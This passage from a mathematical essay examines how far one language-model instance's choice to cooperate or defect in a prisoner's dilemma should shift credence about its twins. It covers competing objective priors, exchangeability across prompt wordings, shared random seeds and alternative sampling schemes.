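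The problem appears when one asks about pairs of instances. Someone who doesn't know how often one instance cooperates might take a uniform prior over θ, while someone who doesn't know how often two instances both cooperate might take one over θ². The uniform prior over θ² is equivalent to a Beta(2, 1) prior over θ, with a mean of 2/3 and a Δ of 1/4. Although both people started from ignorance, they assign different probabilities to the first action and disagree about how far it should shift the credence about the twin.

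#### The case for the Haldane prior

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that ignorance does determine a single prior. As Terenin and Draper restate the argument, someone completely ignorant of the two action rates should be just as ignorant after multiplying each rate by its own positive constant and rescaling the two to sum to 1. This multiplies the odds of cooperation by a constant, so it shifts the log-odds by a constant. Only a density that is flat in the log-odds stays the same under every such shift, and that density is the Haldane prior.

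For a language model, log-odds are a natural scale. If a model must immediately answer with one of two tokens, the log-odds of θ at a temperature of 1 are the difference between the two tokens' scores. A reasoner could plausibly claim not to know that difference. But a usable flat prior over it needs endpoints, and those endpoints determine Δ. If the difference is equally likely to lie anywhere between −5 and 5, Δ is 0.61. Widening the range to ±10 gives 0.80, and ±100 gives 0.98. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) warn about this kind of case in *Overall Objective Priors*. When a flat prior of infinite weight fails to produce a proper posterior, replacing it with a very wide but finite one gives an essentially arbitrary result that depends on the chosen width.

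Terenin and Draper extend Jaynes's argument to any number of outcomes, and their predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies. This is reasonable after a thousand replies, but after one reply it means being certain that every further reply will match the first word for word, which anyone who has used a chatbot knows is false. The prediction fails because it assumes complete ignorance, and a reasoner who knows that a sampler chooses the words is not completely ignorant.

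Someone who starts with the Haldane prior and sees one cooperation and one defection ends up with the uniform prior. One could therefore recommend the uniform prior to a reasoner who knows that both actions are possible. This is easy to know about a sampled model but not very useful, because a possible action might occur only once in a billion runs.

#### Jeffreys's several priors

Harold Jeffreys proposed a general rule to avoid the dependence on scale. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) reviews it at length. The rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data distinguish nearby values of a quantity. One action carries Fisher information of 1/(θ(1 − θ)) about θ, so the rule gives the Beta(½, ½) prior. Applying the rule to θ² or to the log-odds gives the same credences about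 θ, so nobody has to choose a scale first. Berger and colleagues say that for well-behaved problems with one unknown, this rule gives the optimal objective prior from many perspectives.

Yet Jeffreys didn't use that prior for everything. Kass and Wasserman report that an earlier rule of his gave a constant density to an unknown confined to a bounded interval, as θ is, and that he also used a flat prior for an unknown probability when testing hypotheses. He later proposed another prior because confidence in general laws seemed to grow too slowly under the uniform one. This prior, as described in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020), puts weight k on "never" and the same weight on "always", and spreads the rest evenly. With an unlimited series of runs, Δ is then (1 + 4k)/3. If k is ¼, one cooperation gives a 50% credence that the model always cooperates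 and an 83% credence that the twin does. Under the uniform prior, the credence that the model always cooperates would stay at zero after any number of cooperations. The 2020 paper calls the construction ingenious but ad hoc.

Jeffreys's own proposals give Δ values of 1/3, 1/2 and, with k = ¼, 2/3. This disagreement came to trouble him less than his early work would suggest. In 1931 he held that a proposition has exactly one probability on a given set of data, and that anyone who assigns another is wrong. Later, as Kass and Wasserman document, he compared choosing a prior to choosing units of measurement, which an international body could settle by agreement. When the statistician Leonard Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing", Jeffreys replied that no definition was needed.

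Units can be set by convention because a length in feet converts exactly into metres. There is no such conversion between a Δ of 1/3 and a Δ of 2/3, so two instances that follow different conventions really do disagree about their twins.

#### Many possible actions

The candidates drift further apart as the number of actions grows. Hutter lists the total strength s that each implies for d possible outcomes, including a prior due to Wilfred Perks that shares a total count of 1 among them. The values of Δ follow from 1/(s + 1):

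| Prior | Strength s | Δ with 2 actions | Δ with 10 actions | Δ with 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | d | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Jeffreys | d/2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| Perks | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Near-Haldane | close to 0 | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |

Berger and colleagues illustrate the problem with 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior adds half a virtual observation to every category, about 500 in all, which far outweigh the three real ones. The two observed categories get a combined probability of only 0.8%. The uniform prior gives them even less, 0.5%. Berger and colleagues recommend Perks's prior, which adds about 1/1,000 to each category. The two categories then get about 50% and 25%.

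The same trouble can arise with just two actions if the reasoner starts from the replies that lead to them. Suppose a model can give 1,000 replies, half of which end in cooperation. A uniform prior over the distribution of replies implies a Beta(500, 500) prior over θ. Someone who claimed to know nothing about the replies would be almost certain that the model cooperates about half the time, and Δ would be 0.001. With a realistic number of possible replies, Δ would be practically zero. Perks's prior over the same replies gives Beta(½, ½) however many there are, as long as half end in cooperation.

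Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, argues that Perks's prior is inadequate when some categories have no observations, and that there is no need to abandon the uniform prior. This objection matters here because after a single action every other action has a count of zero. Berger and colleagues write in their *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) that after many years they had admitted to themselves that they wouldn't find a general solution.

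#### Sets of priors

Another response is to give up on a single prior. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) follows the statistician Peter Walley in requiring that an ignorant reasoner treat all outcomes alike, and that their opinion about an outcome not depend on how they divide up the alternatives. No single prior meets both requirements, because if "defect" is split into "defect" and "refuse to play", treating all outcomes alike lowers the credence in cooperation from 1/2 to 1/3.

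Walley proposes using every Dirichlet prior of a given strength s at once, whatever its mean, and Hutter develops this approach. Before any action, the credence that an instance cooperates then ranges from 0 to 1. With s = 1, it narrows to between ½ and 1 after a cooperation, and to between 0 and ½ after a defection. These ranges accurately reflect not knowing m. But every prior in the set has the same strength, so they all give the same Δ, which is ½ when s = 1. Walley suggests an s between 1 and 2, which puts Δ between ⅓ and ½.

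The reasoner therefore still has to choose the number that matters most here. They could avoid the choice by allowing every possible prior, but *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* notes that they would then never learn anything, because their range of credences would stay as wide after an observation as before.

#### Why one observation leaves so much to the prior

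In Hutter's formula, the data have weight n/(n + s). For a single action this is 1/(1 + s), which equals Δ. Going from Beta(0.05, 0.05) to the uniform prior cuts that weight from 0.91 to 0.33. After a hundred actions, the two weights would differ by only about two percentage points. Kass and Wasserman conclude that default priors are reasonable with plenty of data, but that trusting any of them is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. Their warning applies here because one action is the smallest possible sample.

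The action also can't help the reasoner choose between the priors. Every prior in the first table gives cooperation and defection a probability of ½ each, so neither action would be evidence for one of the five over another. Berger and colleagues suggest treating the strength of a Dirichlet prior as a further unknown and updating it on the data. This works in their example with three observations because two of them fell into the same category, which favours a low strength. A single observation can't show any repetition, so the reasoner's opinion about the strength doesn't change.

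That opinion must come from the reasoner's general knowledge of language models. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* reaches a similar conclusion about estimating the rate of an event that hasn't yet happened in the sample. Supposedly uninformative priors give conflicting results, and choosing one to be conservative can backfire when the result is used for a prediction or decision. The paper instead recommends being candid and building the prior from all available information. An instance that believes models answer most prompts of this kind the same way nearly every time should therefore use a prior with a small a + b, even though one action will then shift its credence a lot.

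## How does the shift change as more samples are seen?

Each run that a reasoner observes adds one to the strength of a beta prior. Someone who starts with Beta(a, b) and sees n runs on the same prompt, k of them ending in cooperation, moves to Beta(a + k, b + n − k). For the next action, then,

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{a+b+n+1}$$

As before, m and v describe the reasoner's credences just before the next action, so they now take the earlier runs into account. Starting from the uniform prior, four possible records give these values:

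| Runs seen | Credence that the next instance cooperates | After one more cooperation | After one more defection | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1/3 |
| 1, a cooperation | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1/4 |
| 8, with 6 cooperations | 0.700 | 0.727 | 0.636 | 1/11 |
| 98, with 69 cooperations | 0.700 | 0.703 | 0.693 | 1/101 |

The last two records lead to the same credence, 0.7, but the longer one supports it much better. The standard deviation of the reasoner's credences about θ (the square root of v) is 14 percentage points after 8 runs and under 5 after 98. *BDA3 Chapter 2 Exercise 5*, a worked solution to a problem from the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, shows that v is at most 1/(4(n + 3)) after n runs from a uniform prior, however the runs turn out.

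More runs therefore reduce both the reasoner's uncertainty about θ and the effect of the next action on their credence, but the second shrinks faster. Since v = m(1 − m)Δ, the standard deviation shrinks only as the square root of Δ. Between the third record and the fourth, Δ falls about ninefold and the standard deviation about threefold. After 98 runs, the reasoner's estimate of θ could easily be off by five points, yet whether the next instance cooperates or defects makes only a one-point difference to their credence.

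Under a beta prior, unlike other priors, Δ depends on the number of runs but not on their results. A reasoner can therefore work out in advance how little the hundredth action will matter, without knowing what their credence will be by then.

### Only two possible rates

Suppose a reasoner is sure that a model is nearly consistent but has no idea which action it favours. They think θ is either 0.02 or 0.98, with equal credence. Before any runs, m is 0.5 and v is 0.48² = 0.23, so Δ is 0.92. Each cooperation then multiplies the odds in favour of 0.98 by 0.98/0.02, or 49, and each defection divides them by 49. The last column of this table gives Δ for a beta prior with the same mean and the same initial Δ:

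| Runs seen | Credence that θ is 0.98 | Credence that the next instance cooperates | Δ | Δ under the beta prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.500 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| C | 98% | 0.961 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| C, C | 99.96% | 0.980 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| C, D | 50% | 0.500 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

The first drop is the same under both priors because Δ after one run depends only on the prior averages of θ, θ² and θ³, and when a prior is symmetric about one half, the first two averages fix the third. The priors give different results after a second cooperation, which nearly settles the rate for a reasoner who allows only two rates but leaves a range of high rates plausible for one with a beta prior. If a defection follows the first cooperation instead, the two cancel exactly under the two-rate prior and Δ rises from 0.48 back to 0.92, whereas Δ can never rise under a beta prior.

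A low Δ also doesn't guarantee that a credence is well founded. If the model's θ is really 0.7 and the reasoner sees 70 cooperations in 100 runs, the 40 surplus cooperations favour 0.98 over 0.02 by 49⁴⁰ to 1. Δ is then practically zero, and the reasoner is 98% confident of cooperation from a model that cooperates 70% of the time. Updating alone will never make the reasoner drop the assumption that θ is either 0.98 or 0.02, though a sensible person would drop it long before the hundredth run.

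Meulemans and colleagues rule out this kind of failure by assumption. In their theory, an agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, converge to the true probabilities as its history grows. This happens if its prior gives some weight to the true description of the world, including the agent. They call this condition a grain of truth, and the reasoner with two rates doesn't meet it.

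### When a surprise widens the spread

After a cooperation and then a defection, the reasoner with two rates is less sure of θ than after the cooperation alone. A sample can also make someone with a beta prior less sure of θ. Someone with a Beta(1, 9) prior expects cooperation one time in ten, and their v is 0.0082. If an instance cooperates, they move to Beta(2, 9), and v rises by half, to 0.0124. Δ still falls, from 1/11 to 1/12, because it is v divided by m(1 − m), and m(1 − m) rises by a larger proportion than v, from 0.09 to 0.15.

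*Posterior variance* (2026) draws a similar distinction between variance and precision, which is a prior's weight against new data. In the beta model, unexpected data may raise the variance, but the precision always increases. The exercise solution then uses the same Beta(1, 9) prior in a more extreme case, where nine cooperations in ten runs leave v at 1/84, or 0.0119, higher than before the first run.

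For a Beta(a, b) prior of strength s = a + b, a cooperation widens the spread only if the prior mean is below s/(3s + 2), which is always less than a third. *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker statement, that a cooperation always narrows the spread if b is at most 2a, which means the prior mean is at least a third. By symmetry, a defection always narrows the spread if the prior mean is at most two thirds.

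In the binomial model with a uniform prior, the posterior variance never exceeds its starting value, but it can rise as more samples are seen. After three successes it is 2/75, or about 0.027. A failure on the next run raises it to 0.032, and after two more failures it is 2/72, or about 0.028, which is still higher than it was after the three successes. *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011), a post on a statistics blog, gave the binomial model as one where the variance can only fall, but a comment beneath it corrects this.

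With some priors, a surprise raises Δ as well. In a comment on the 2026 post about additional data, Jonathan Rougier describes someone who is almost certain of one precise hypothesis but doesn't rule out a much vaguer one. For an action rate, this could be 99% credence that θ is 0.01 and 1% credence spread evenly over every value from 0 to 1. The credence that an instance cooperates is then 1.5%, and Δ is 0.22. If the instance cooperates, credence in the vague hypothesis rises from 1% to 34%, and the credence that the next instance cooperates rises to 23%. Δ rises to 0.65, because a second cooperation would raise that 23% to 73% and a defection would lower it to 8%.

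An instance that has read how reliably models defect in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas might have credences much like these. Seeing one cooperation would mostly make it doubt what it had read. It would consider a wide range of cooperation rates plausible only after that, so the next action would shift its credence far more than the first.

#### Why the spread still falls on average

The law of total variance divides a reasoner's spread into two parts. If X is the next action,

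$$v = E[\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[\theta\mid X])$$

The first term is the average spread that remains once the reasoner knows the action. The second is the variance of the updated mean, which measures how much the action is likely to move their credence. A variance can't be negative, so the average remaining spread can't exceed v.

Its size follows from Δ. The updated mean takes one of two values that lie Δ apart, with probabilities m and 1 − m. Its variance is therefore m(1 − m)Δ², which equals vΔ, and the average remaining spread is

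$$E[\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid X)] = v(1-\Delta)$$

So Δ is also the fraction of the spread v that a reasoner should expect the next action to remove. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, v has a 10% chance of rising from 0.0082 to 0.0124 and a 90% chance of falling to 0.0069. Its expected value is 0.0074, which is 10/11 of the original.

A rise in variance doesn't mean the reasoner must have been too certain beforehand, though one reader of the 2011 post wrote that it does. The person with the Beta(1, 9) prior had already given a 10% chance to the outcome that leaves them less sure, and seeing that outcome doesn't show the 10% was a mistake.

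### How many runs has an instance seen?

An instance deciding whether to cooperate has usually seen no runs, because it has no memory of earlier ones and its prompt doesn't include the developer's logs. But it may have learned something about how its model behaves from training or documentation, and that knowledge can substitute for observed runs. A reasoner whose Δ is 0.05 will shift as little after one action as someone who started from a uniform prior and has seen 17 runs.

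Giving a model its own record improves its self-predictions only modestly. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates on other parts of an evaluation, the correlation between predicted and actual rates rose from 0.04 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, a separate model given the same records, reached 0.28. The models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own history than from another model's. An instance with a log therefore seems to have little or no advantage over another predictor with the same log, and may be slightly worse at using it.

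Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the narrow kind of rate they had trained on, but the finetuning also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. Putting the record in the prompt causes a similar problem, because θ belongs to one exact prompt. Adding the line "you cooperated in 50 of 5,000 earlier runs" makes a new prompt with its own θ, and none of those 5,000 runs sampled it. The log may still be a good guide, but the instance can't just set n to 5,000.

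An agent that keeps its memory can accumulate samples of its own actions. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe update on each of their own actions as well as on what they observe, so their history is a record of these samples. The conventional agents used for comparison update only on observations, so their own actions never add to n, however long they run.

Developers can run a model as many times as they are willing to pay for. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers evaluate models with the same updating rule. For each test question, the evaluator starts with a uniform prior over the possible grades, runs the model repeatedly and updates. The team tested eleven models this way on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with up to 80 runs per question. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, 80 runs reduce Δ to 1/83.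 The evaluator stops adding runs once the range of plausible success rates is narrow enough.

The method can also use earlier results as its prior, for example from an older version of the model. If there are D earlier runs, Δ after 80 new ones is 1/(D + 83). This gives each run of the old version the same weight as a run of the new one, which is too much if the update changed the model's behaviour on that question.

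Suppose a developer starts with a uniform prior, runs the prisoner's dilemma prompt 5,000 times and sees 50 cooperations. Their credence that the next instance cooperates is then 1.02%, and it rises to 1.04% if one more instance cooperates. An instance with a uniform prior and no access to the developer's results would go from 50% to 67% on the evidence of that one cooperation. Both update correctly on what they know. The instance's 50% and 67% are both poor forecasts of what its twin will do, because it had no way of knowing about the 5,000 runs.

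### One action and many twins

So far we have considered a single twin, but thousands of instances of a popular model may be running on the same prompt. With N twins, the expected number of cooperators is N times the credence that a given twin cooperates, whether or not the twins' actions are independent. That credence is higher by Δ if this instance cooperates than if it defects, so the expected number is higher by NΔ. With 30 twins and a uniform prior, an instance should expect 20 cooperators if it cooperates and 10 if it defects.

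Actual outcomes can vary widely around these averages, because the twins' actions are still correlated with each other after this instance has acted. The correlation between any two of them is the updated Δ, which here is 1/4. When each of the 30 actions has a 2/3 chance of being cooperation, this correlation gives the number of cooperators a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.6 if the actions were independent.

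*BDA3 Chapter 2 Exercise 5* shows that under a uniform prior, every possible number of successes is equally likely, so each number of cooperators from 0 to 30 starts with a probability of 1/31. If this instance cooperates, the probability that k twins cooperate becomes (k + 1)/496. The probability that all 30 cooperate is then 1/16, compared with about five in a million if each twin cooperated independently with probability 2/3. There is still a 13% chance that 10 or fewer cooperate.

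Adding twins doesn't make this instance's action a better guide to the group. NΔ grows in proportion to N, but with many twins the standard deviation of the number of cooperators does too, because all the twins share the same unknown θ. For the developer with 5,000 logged runs, the expected number of cooperators among a million twins differs by about 200 depending on what one instance chooses, while the standard deviation of the number of cooperators is about 1,400. Whether a difference of 200 should affect what an instance does depends on how much it values each cooperator.

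## What if the two instances are not interchangeable?

Two instances of one model often have different instructions, tools or conversation histories. Each then has its own action rate, and they are no longer twins in the strict sense. One instance's action can still be evidence about the other's, but the strength of that evidence depends on how strongly the reasoner expects the two rates to be correlated.

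### The swap test

The actions of instances 1 and 2 are exchangeable for a reasoner if swapping the labels changes none of the probabilities the reasoner assigns. For example, the reasoner's credence that 1 cooperates and 2 defects has to equal their credence that 2 cooperates and 1 defects.

Whether the two actions are exchangeable depends on what the reasoner knows, and the instances don't have to be alike. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a blog post, criticizes the statistician Kempthorne for thinking that "exchangeable" meant "identical". Suppose a researcher knows that one instance got a prompt with a θ of 0.9 and the other a prompt with a θ of 0.1, but not which got which. Swapping the labels doesn't change the researcher's probabilities, so the actions are exchangeable, though the pair can't be extended to a longer exchangeable series. If one instance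 cooperates, it probably had the first prompt, so the other probably didn't, and Δ is −0.64. The actions would not be exchangeable for an instance that can read its own prompt and knows the other's is different.

Two instances are often not exchangeable if their prompts are worded differently. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two wordings of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. The canonical wording calls the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the moralized wording calls them "Cooperate fairly with the other person" and "Exploit the other person for personal gain". Anyone who expects the moralized wording to make a model less likely to defect will assign different probabilities when the two instances' actions are swapped. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a game as sharing between friends instead of as business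 raises cooperation by 31 percentage points across three models and four games. It used reconstructed published rates, not new runs, and scaled the effect down as a precaution.

Rewording a game doesn't always change how a model plays it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a game about contributing to a common pool as a community project. A Llama model contributed 93.5% of its tokens under the original wording and 94.0% under the new one, although the second figure comes from a single simulation.

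Instances in different roles usually fail the test too. If one instance proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, they aren't choosing between the same actions. One can still calculate Δ after picking an outcome for each, such as "offers an even split" and "refuses a low offer".

A reasoner also has grounds to distinguish the instances if they use different versions of the model or different setups around it. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy would need the same base model, prompt, surrounding agent software and quantization (the precision with which the weights are stored). Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats a different harness (the software that supplies an agent's system prompt and tools) as a different prompt. Conversation history matters too. *Stop Drawing Scientific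 Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how the prompt represents earlier rounds.

### Partial exchangeability

*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) quotes de Finetti's 1938 discussion of this problem, which uses two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, we may treat all their tosses as exchangeable. If they are completely different, we may treat the tosses of one as irrelevant to the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one still affect our opinion about the other, but the effect is "less direct".

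The last case calls for partial exchangeability, which means that reordering outcomes within a group doesn't change any probabilities, but moving outcomes between groups may change them. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) gives the example of exam results, where students may be exchangeable within schools but not between them. For language models, a group is all the runs of one model with exactly the same prompt and setup. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) describes ordinary exchangeability as the special case where the reasoner ignores which group an outcome came from.

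De Finetti's theorem carries over. As Diaconis (2022) explains in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*, if there are two groups with two possible outcomes and both series could go on forever, the reasoner's credences contain exactly one joint prior μ over the pair of rates. The probability of a record with k₁ cooperations in n₁ runs of one group and k₂ in n₂ runs of the other is

$$\int \theta_1^{k_1}(1-\theta_1)^{n_1-k_1}\,\theta_2^{k_2}(1-\theta_2)^{n_2-k_2}\,d\mu(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

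μ is a distribution over a square with θ₁ along one side and θ₂ along the other. A reasoner who is sure that the rates are equal puts all the weight on the diagonal, which is the case of a single shared θ. For instances that are almost exchangeable, de Finetti suggested a density proportional to exp(−A(θ₁ − θ₂)²), which concentrates near the diagonal when A is large. With A = 0 the rates are unrelated and Δ is 0. With A = 10 they typically differ by about 20 percentage points and Δ is 0.20, and with A = 100 they differ by about 7 points and Δ is 0.29. As A grows, Δ approaches 1/3, its value for a shared rate with a uniform prior. *Approximate exchangeability and de Finetti priors in 2022* (Diaconis, 2023) reviews this approach and modern ways of computing with it.

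Statisticians often build the joint prior in two stages instead, treating each group's rate as a draw from a common distribution that is itself unknown. This suits groups whose labels carry no information about their rates. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* illustrates the condition with clinical trials in several hospitals. If every hospital gives the same treatment, a statistician can treat the hospitals' success rates as exchangeable. If the doses differ, the prior should make the rates similar where the doses are similar. Similarly, someone who knows that two prompts contain about as much moralizing as each other should expect their action rates to be closer than those of a moralizing prompt and a neutral one.

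Later theorems cover tables, such as one with a row for each model and a column for each wording. *More Uses of Exchangeability* describes a representation that applies if a reasoner could reorder the rows and the columns without changing any probability. Each entry then depends on a factor common to the table, one for its row, one for its column and one of its own. Two instances of one model given different wordings would share the row factor, and two different models given the same wording would share the column factor.

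### The credence difference with two rates

Let instance 1 have rate θ₁ with prior mean m₁, and instance 2 have rate θ₂ with prior mean m₂. If the sampler draws the two runs independently, the credence that both cooperate is the average of θ₁θ₂, which is m₁m₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂). The same divisions as before give

$$P(Y=1\mid X=1)=m_2+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{m_1},\qquad P(Y=1\mid X=0)=m_2-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{1-m_1}$$

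and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{m_1(1-m_1)}$$

If the two rates have the same mean and the same variance v, and their correlation is r, then their covariance is rv, so the earlier Δ is multiplied by r. For example, with a uniform prior over each rate and r = 0.6, Δ falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

A difference in means doesn't by itself weaken the evidence. If a reasoner knew that a friendlier wording adds exactly 30 points to a model's cooperation rate, whatever that rate is, r would be 1. An action under the businesslike wording would then shift the reasoner's credence about an instance given the friendlier wording as much as it shifts the credence about a twin given the same wording. The 31-point effect in *Same Game, Different Story* therefore doesn't determine r.

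The correlation can also be negative. Suppose a reasoner suspects that a model picks actions by their position in the list, as Gemma 4 did in Foster's game, but doesn't know whether it always picks the first or always the last. If the two instances' prompts list the actions in opposite orders, one instance's cooperation rate is 1 whenever the other's is 0. Both r and Δ are then −1, and cooperation by one instance guarantees defection by the other.

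#### Two wordings of one game

Take the first-round action under the canonical and moralized wordings, and suppose a reasoner thinks the model is one of three kinds:

| Kind of model | Credence | Rate, canonical wording | Rate, moralized wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually defects | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Depends on the wording | 30% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Usually cooperates | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The prior means are 0.26 for the canonical wording and 0.50 for the moralized one. The average of θ₁θ₂ is 0.194, so the covariance is 0.194 − 0.26 × 0.50 = 0.064, and r is 0.5. The formulas then give these credences:

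| Wording of the observed run | Wording of the other run | Other cooperates, if observed run cooperates | Other cooperates, if observed run defects | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Canonical | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Canonical | Moralized | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Moralized | Canonical | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Moralized | Moralized | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

An action is weaker evidence about behavior under the other wording than under its own, and this evidence is stronger in one direction than in the other. Cooperation under the canonical wording raises the credence that the model usually cooperates from 20% to 69%. Cooperation under the moralized wording raises it only to 36%, because a model whose behavior depends on the wording would have cooperated too. Δ therefore no longer equals the correlation between the two actions, which is 0.29 in both directions.

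#### How large might r be?

Instances of one base model have an obvious reason to behave alike. Meulemans and colleagues add that agents may arrive at the same strategy independently, which could happen even with models from different companies.

Benchmark questions give a rough idea of r across wordings if a correct answer is treated as cooperation. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or paraphrasing. They split the variance in correctness into a part due to the question and a part due to the wording, which accounted for up to half of a model's variance. For a reasoner who doesn't know how hard a question is, the question's part is roughly the covariance between two runs on different wordings of it. Dividing this by the total variance gives a Δ of about one half for the most sensitive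 models and more for the others. Since each wording was run only once, the wording's part also includes sampling noise, so r should be higher than Δ.

Some of that sensitivity may be an artifact of scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and traced much of the variation to scoring methods that missed correct answers when they were phrased unexpectedly. Using a language model as the judge reduced the variation substantially. On one multiple-choice exam, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. But when a question has a correct answer, a capable model tends to give it however the question is worded. A prisoner's dilemma has no agreed correct answer, so r could well be lower there.

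### Dependence that remains once the rates are known

The formula for Δ assumes that the sampler draws the runs independently. Without that assumption, the covariance of the actions has a second term:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)+E[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y\mid\theta_1,\theta_2)]$$

The added term is the average covariance left for someone who knows both rates. Dividing the total by m₁(1 − m₁) again gives Δ.

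#### Shared seeds and cached replies

A shared random seed makes this term positive. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing models using the same seed, so that none is favored by chance. The shared seed leaves each model's distribution of replies unchanged and affects only which replies occur together.

If a reply is a single token, either "cooperate" or "defect", the sampler in effect draws a number between 0 and 1 and cooperates if it is below θ. With a shared seed, both instances get the same number. Suppose a reasoner knows that the first instance's rate is 0.3 and the second's is 0.5. Both instances then cooperate 30% of the time, compared with 15% under independent sampling. If the first cooperates, the second is certain to, and if the first defects, the second cooperates with probability 0.29.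 Δ is therefore 0.71, even though the reasoner already knows both rates.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the covariance is positive for any two models that choose between two such tokens, given a suitable sampler. With more than two tokens, they prove it for models that are similar enough. In their benchmark experiments, sharing seeds reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. If the instances reason at length first, the effect probably fades once their texts diverge, because the same random numbers then select among different continuations.

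Two instances with the same prompt and the same seed produce the same reply if the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. Δ is then 1 under any prior, even for the engineer who knows that θ is 1%. The same is true if a server stores the reply to one call and returns it for the next, since the two calls then share one sample.

#### Sampling for diversity

Other methods make samples differ. *Multiprocess parallel antithetic coupling for backward and forward Markov Chain Monte Carlo* describes using a random number U for one draw and 1 − U for the other. If two twins draw single-token answers this way, each cooperating when its number is below θ, and θ is known to be one half, then exactly one of them cooperates and Δ is −1. With a uniform prior over θ, the variance of θ adds 1/12 to the covariance and the paired draws subtract 1/12, so Δ is 0.

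*Arithmetic Sampling* (2022), by Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, describes a sampling method for language models. The method assigns each possible reply a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with length equal to the reply's probability. It then picks replies at evenly spaced points, after shifting all the points by the same random amount. Each reply on its own still follows the model's distribution, but with two samples, the same reply can't occur twice if its probability is below one third. Twins sampled this way that answer with one token and have a θ of 0.3 would therefore never both cooperate. If they reason first, the guarantee rules out only identical text, and the replies that end in cooperation are scattered along the line, so both twins could cooperate.

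*CorrSynth* (2024) generates two texts together and makes tokens that suit one text less likely in the other. This changes the distribution of each text as well as how the two depend on each other, so an action rate measured in ordinary runs would no longer apply.

#### Greedy decoding

In the limit of greedy decoding (temperature zero), θ is either 0 or 1. For twins, Δ is then 1 unless the reasoner already knows which action the model takes. For two wordings, Δ equals r if the prior means are equal.

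A model can have a greedy θ of 1 without strongly favouring cooperation. It could cooperate on every greedy run but on only 40% of sampled ones. Messing points out that greedy decoding gives a single output even when the probabilities are spread over many tokens, and that early choices in a long chain of reasoning can lead to an unrepresentative answer. Real systems also aren't always deterministic at temperature zero. Messing cites an experiment in which accuracy at that setting varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

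### When an instance sees its own reasoning

An instance that reasons before acting has its reasoning as evidence, as well as its action. Suppose a model can cooperate for two reasons. It misreads the payoffs on 5% of runs, and it may also accept an argument that similar players should cooperate. A reasoner has 20% credence that the model accepts this argument on 80% of runs, and 80% credence that it never accepts it.

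The prior mean is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.21. Someone who sees only that one instance cooperated should raise their credence that its twin will cooperate from 21% to 70%. If they also see the argument about similar players in its reasoning, their credence should rise to 85%, because only a model that sometimes accepts the argument could have produced it. If they see the misreading instead, their credence should stay at 21%, because misreadings are equally common whether or not the model ever accepts the argument. About three-quarters of cooperations come from the argument and the rest from the misreading, so the weighted average of 85% and 21% is 70%.

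An instance should therefore use the shift for its whole reply, because the Δ for the bare action is only an average over possible replies. Even a defection can raise the credence that the twin cooperates, if the instance came close to cooperating in its reasoning. There is a separate dispute about whether knowing one's own motives could remove the evidence altogether.

Models can also overestimate how similar another model is to them when they read its reasoning. Kundu and colleagues asked models to rate this similarity from the other model's answers, its explanations or both. Ratings were consistently lower when the models saw only the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, models gave quite different answers but still judged each other highly similar when they could read the explanations. Two instances may likewise share a style of argument but choose different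 actions.

### When only some runs are reported or continued

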